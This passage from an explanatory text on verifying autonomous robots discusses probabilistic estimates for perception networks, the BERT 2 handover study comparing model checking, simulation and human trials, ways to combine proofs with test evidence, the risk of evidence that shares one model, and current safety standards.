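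The results also differ greatly from ordinary test scores. The table compares two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Adversarial training means training on images altered to mislead the network.

| Training | Error on ordinary test images | Estimated probability of misclassification |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 8.5% | 31.5% |
| Adversarial | 16.3% | 9.7% |

The two measures rank the networks in opposite order. The estimate depends on how much noise the method adds to each image and on the assumption that all noise patterns in a cell are equally likely. If the robot's camera is less noisy than the method assumes, the ordinary test is probably the better guide. The 9.7% is also suspiciously low, since added noise should not make a network more accurate. A likely reason is that the sample includes training images, on which this network's error rate is only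 0.13%. The York guidance would not count training images as verification data.

The method has other acknowledged weaknesses. If a cell contains no labelled image, it treats the network's most frequent answer as correct, which can hide a region where the network is usually wrong. It also assesses only classification, leaving the detector's location errors, delays and tracking to future work. The estimate is therefore more useful for comparing versions of a network, with the noise assumption stated, than as the figure in the perception goal. For the delivery robot, 370 observed missions are stronger evidence because they need no assumption about artificial noise.

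### Do the models match the robot?

A proof can be correct but describe a model that differs from the real robot. Webster, Western and colleagues (2016), in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, looked for such differences by studying one task in three ways. In the task, a humanoid robot called BERT 2 picks up a table leg and holds it out to a person. It should let go only if the person is looking at the leg, has a hand on it and is pulling gently. The researchers set two possible targets for successful handovers, 95% for a factory and 60% for a research laboratory.

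| Step | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Model checking with guessed sensor accuracy | 99.9995% |
| 100 simulated runs | 80% |
| 100 trials with ten people | 88% |
| 500 simulated runs after adjustments | 87.8% |
| Model checking after corrections | 88.0% |

The simulated robot sometimes dropped the leg, which could not happen in the first formal model. The real robot dropped the leg three times when it picked it up and carried it 100 times, a lower rate than in simulation. The later trials with people produced 12 failures: the robot dropped the leg twice, failed to notice the person's pull seven times, and misjudged the position of the person's hand three times.

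Webster and colleagues used these results to correct the simulator. They gave the objects more realistic weights and materials, and made some simulated people pull more gently. In one of the 500 new runs, the control program crashed because the motion planner took too long to respond, a fault they had not expected.

The formal model was harder to correct. With the measured sensor errors, it still predicted almost 100% success, because it misapplied the error rate. The team had measured how often a sensor error spoiled a whole handover, but the model applied this rate to each reading and let the robot keep trying for up to 100 seconds. Allowing only one reading per sensor lowered the prediction to 90.0%, and adding dropped legs and the crash lowered it to 88.0%.

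The final agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The corrected model effectively multiplies four success rates:

0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998 = 0.880.

The first three come from the trials with people, so the result was bound to be close to 88%. Webster and colleagues summarise the three methods' results as 87.9% ± 0.1%, but 88 successes in 100 trials give a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 94%. That is still enough to show that the robot misses the 95% target and meets the 60% one. They acknowledge that the trials alone would have given a similar success rate. The comparison was most useful when the methods disagreed, because this exposed the missing drops and the misused error rates.

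They also checked other requirements, without making further corrections:

| Requirement | Model checking | Simulation | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not hand over if the person is not ready | Always holds | 53 of 53 | Never arose |
| Hand over if the person is ready | 88.0% | 446 of 446 | 88 of 98 |
| Start at restricted speed | Not in the model | 437 of 500 | 78 of 98 |
| Move the hand slowly within 10 cm of the person | Not in the model | Never arose | 90 of 90 |

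(For restricted speed, the text of the paper gives 78 violations, but its table lists 78 passes and 20 failures, which fits the description of the fault as occasional.)

None of the evidence in the first row addresses the main danger, that the sensors wrongly report that the person is ready. The simulator's check counted the person as ready whenever the sensors reported it. The formal model set the rate of false reports of readiness to zero because the trials had recorded none, but the trials could not have recorded any, since every participant was ready every time. To fill this gap, testers would have to ask people to look away or hold the leg without pulling.

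Other projects have found similar mismatches. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a report on a 2024 research workshop, describes a robot arm for catching space debris. Some of the arm's 20 requirements appeared to hold in simulation, but tests on physical hardware revealed gaps. In *IDDMBSE* (Baras, Damera and colleagues, 2026), a planner used simplified equations of motion to calculate paths that should take three robots to their goals without entering forbidden areas. When the robots followed the paths, two met their requirements, but the third narrowly violated its own.

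Engineers can look for contradictions between a model and a robot, although they cannot prove that the two match in every respect. For the delivery robot, they can replay recorded missions and check that the model allows every decision and every change of belief in the log. If 10,000 independently sampled decisions all fit, then for missions of the same kind, the 95% upper bound on the share that do not fit is 0.03%. This check would not have revealed the false readiness reports, because a log of sensor readings does not show whether the person was ready. A model that allows almost anything would also pass, so the proof has to use the same model as the replay.

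### Combining a proof with a confidence level

Unlike proofs, test results come with a confidence level. Farrell and colleagues call combining the two an open question. They ask whether different methods give different levels of confidence, and whether anyone can calculate an overall level.

The delivery robot's argument does not need a common scale because, as with any contract, the tests check the assumption on which the proof depends. Farrell and colleagues describe a similar approach for a planetary rover. Engineers verify each component with the most suitable method and link the components with contracts. ScenicProver automates this kind of calculation.

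The objection is stronger when several methods check the same claim, as with BERT 2. If a proof, a simulation and a trial all support a claim, most people will trust it more, but there is no accepted formula for how much more they should.

Doubts about the proof itself also have no measured probability. AJPF may have a bug, or someone may have translated the requirement wrongly. Webster and colleagues cite Hawkins and co-authors (2011), who recommend keeping such doubts in a separate *confidence argument*, so that the safety argument stays readable. A rough calculation can then show whether a doubt matters. Suppose reviewers think there is a 2% chance that the proof does not apply to the installed program, and that in this case the robot would set off towards a closed door in 10% of missions. With the scanner as a backup, this adds

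0.02 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.00002,

or one collision in 50,000 missions, a fifth of the permitted rate. The 2% is a judgement, but it shows that a second review of the proof would be worth the effort.

Baras and colleagues use a simpler rule: a design has to pass every kind of check. Their tool VERITAS works from a SysML model, a standard type of engineering diagram that describes a system's structure, behaviour and requirements. It has three parts:

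- A formal part translates diagrams of the robot's behaviour into models for a model checker and tries to prove that they meet the requirements.
- A statistical part estimates failure rates and confidence bounds from simulated runs, for parts of the system that are too complex to prove.
- A run-time part turns the requirements into monitors that raise an alarm if the robot violates one.

The monitors can also compute a margin for each run, which is negative if the run violated the requirement. The three robots that followed planned paths had margins of 0.199, −0.04 and 0.999.

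Requiring a pass from every part prevents a team from using a good test score to excuse a failed proof. But it does not give a probability of an accident, so the team would still need a calculation like the one for the delivery robot. The paper does not report all three of a proof, a failure-rate bound and a monitoring result for the same design, so its examples show that the parts can work but not how much they achieve together.

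### Evidence that shares an assumption

In VERITAS, the proofs, simulated tests and monitors all use one SysML model, so an error in the model can make all three wrong. If an engineer enters "within 0.5 metres" where the customer needed 1.5 metres, all three will check the wrong distance, and the robot may pass every time.

Suppose each of three checks misses 20% of design faults. If they miss faults independently, only 0.8% of faults escape all three. Now suppose that one fault in ten lies in the shared requirement, where no check can find it. The share that escapes rises to

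0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008 = 10.7%,

about 13 times as much. Adding a fourth check based on the same model would hardly help.

Simulators can cause the same problem. Baras and colleagues use simulated runs to calculate how much to enlarge the boxes around detected obstacles so that the robot keeps a safe distance, then demonstrate the result in the same simulated terrain. If the simulator draws bushes too clearly, the boxes will be too small for real bushes, but the robot will still appear safe in the demonstration.

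Farrell and colleagues ask how engineers can be sure that different methods are checking the same property. Using a shared model makes this more likely and lets engineers update a requirement in one place. Kirwan and co-authors (2013), whose work Webster and colleagues describe, instead built their simulator and formal model separately so that one mistake would not affect both.

A sensible compromise is to share the written requirement but have different people translate it for the proof and for the tests. Observers of physical trials should judge them by the original wording. Webster and colleagues judged trials this way against the requirement "if the human is ready, the robot shall hand over the object", using direct observation and video recordings. The comparison showed that the simulator's version of the requirement ignored sensor errors.

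### Current practice and rules

Farrell and colleagues' 11 cases illustrate how researchers combine evidence in practice. One is an underwater vehicle, developed in a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, that follows a pipe or cable. Like the robot Dong and colleagues studied, it is based on the low-cost BlueROV. It has no satellite navigation, ocean currents push it off course, and neural networks interpret its sonar images.

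Its developers divided the mission's objective into smaller claims using GSN and bowtie diagrams. A bowtie diagram places a hazard in the middle, with its causes on one side and its consequences on the other. The developers applied formal verification to the sonar networks and to parts of the closed loop, and checked their models in simulation. During a mission, the vehicle also calculates which positions it could reach under uncertain conditions, and monitors check for violations. Of the 11 cases, this one comes closest to the full combination of argument, proof, testing and monitoring. But the workshop report gives no failure rate for the vehicle and lists uncertainty about its surroundings as an open problem.

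Machine learning is "not central" in eight of the 11 cases. The exceptions are the underwater vehicle, a fire-fighting drone that uses camera and thermal images, and a nuclear inspection robot, for which the industry's requirements restrict machine learning. Simulation is listed as a method in eight cases, but run-time verification in only four. The cases suggest that methods for combining proofs with evidence about learned perception have had few realistic trials, although cases from a research workshop are not a representative sample of industry. Farrell and colleagues observe that most deployed autonomous systems work only under restricted conditions, which makes the context boxes in a GSN diagram as important as the goals.

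Dong and colleagues wrote in 2021 that existing safety standards could not be applied to systems with learned components. Newer documents fill some of the gaps. In aviation, the software standard DO-178C requires developers to trace requirements through to code and tests, which is difficult for a trained network. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance therefore calls for "learning assurance", meaning evidence about the data and the training process. For road vehicles, ISO 26262 covers faults in electronics and software, while ISO 21448 (2022) covers systems that work as designed but not well enough, such as a detector that misses a pedestrian. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance on AI, and the American standard UL 4600 calls for a complete safety case for a self-driving vehicle. ISO published a new edition of its industrial robot standard, ISO 10218, in 2025. The EU's 2023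 Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires an outside body to assess safety components whose "self-evolving behaviour" relies on machine learning. Several of these documents are still changing, so a builder should confirm which edition applies before settling on the argument's top goal.
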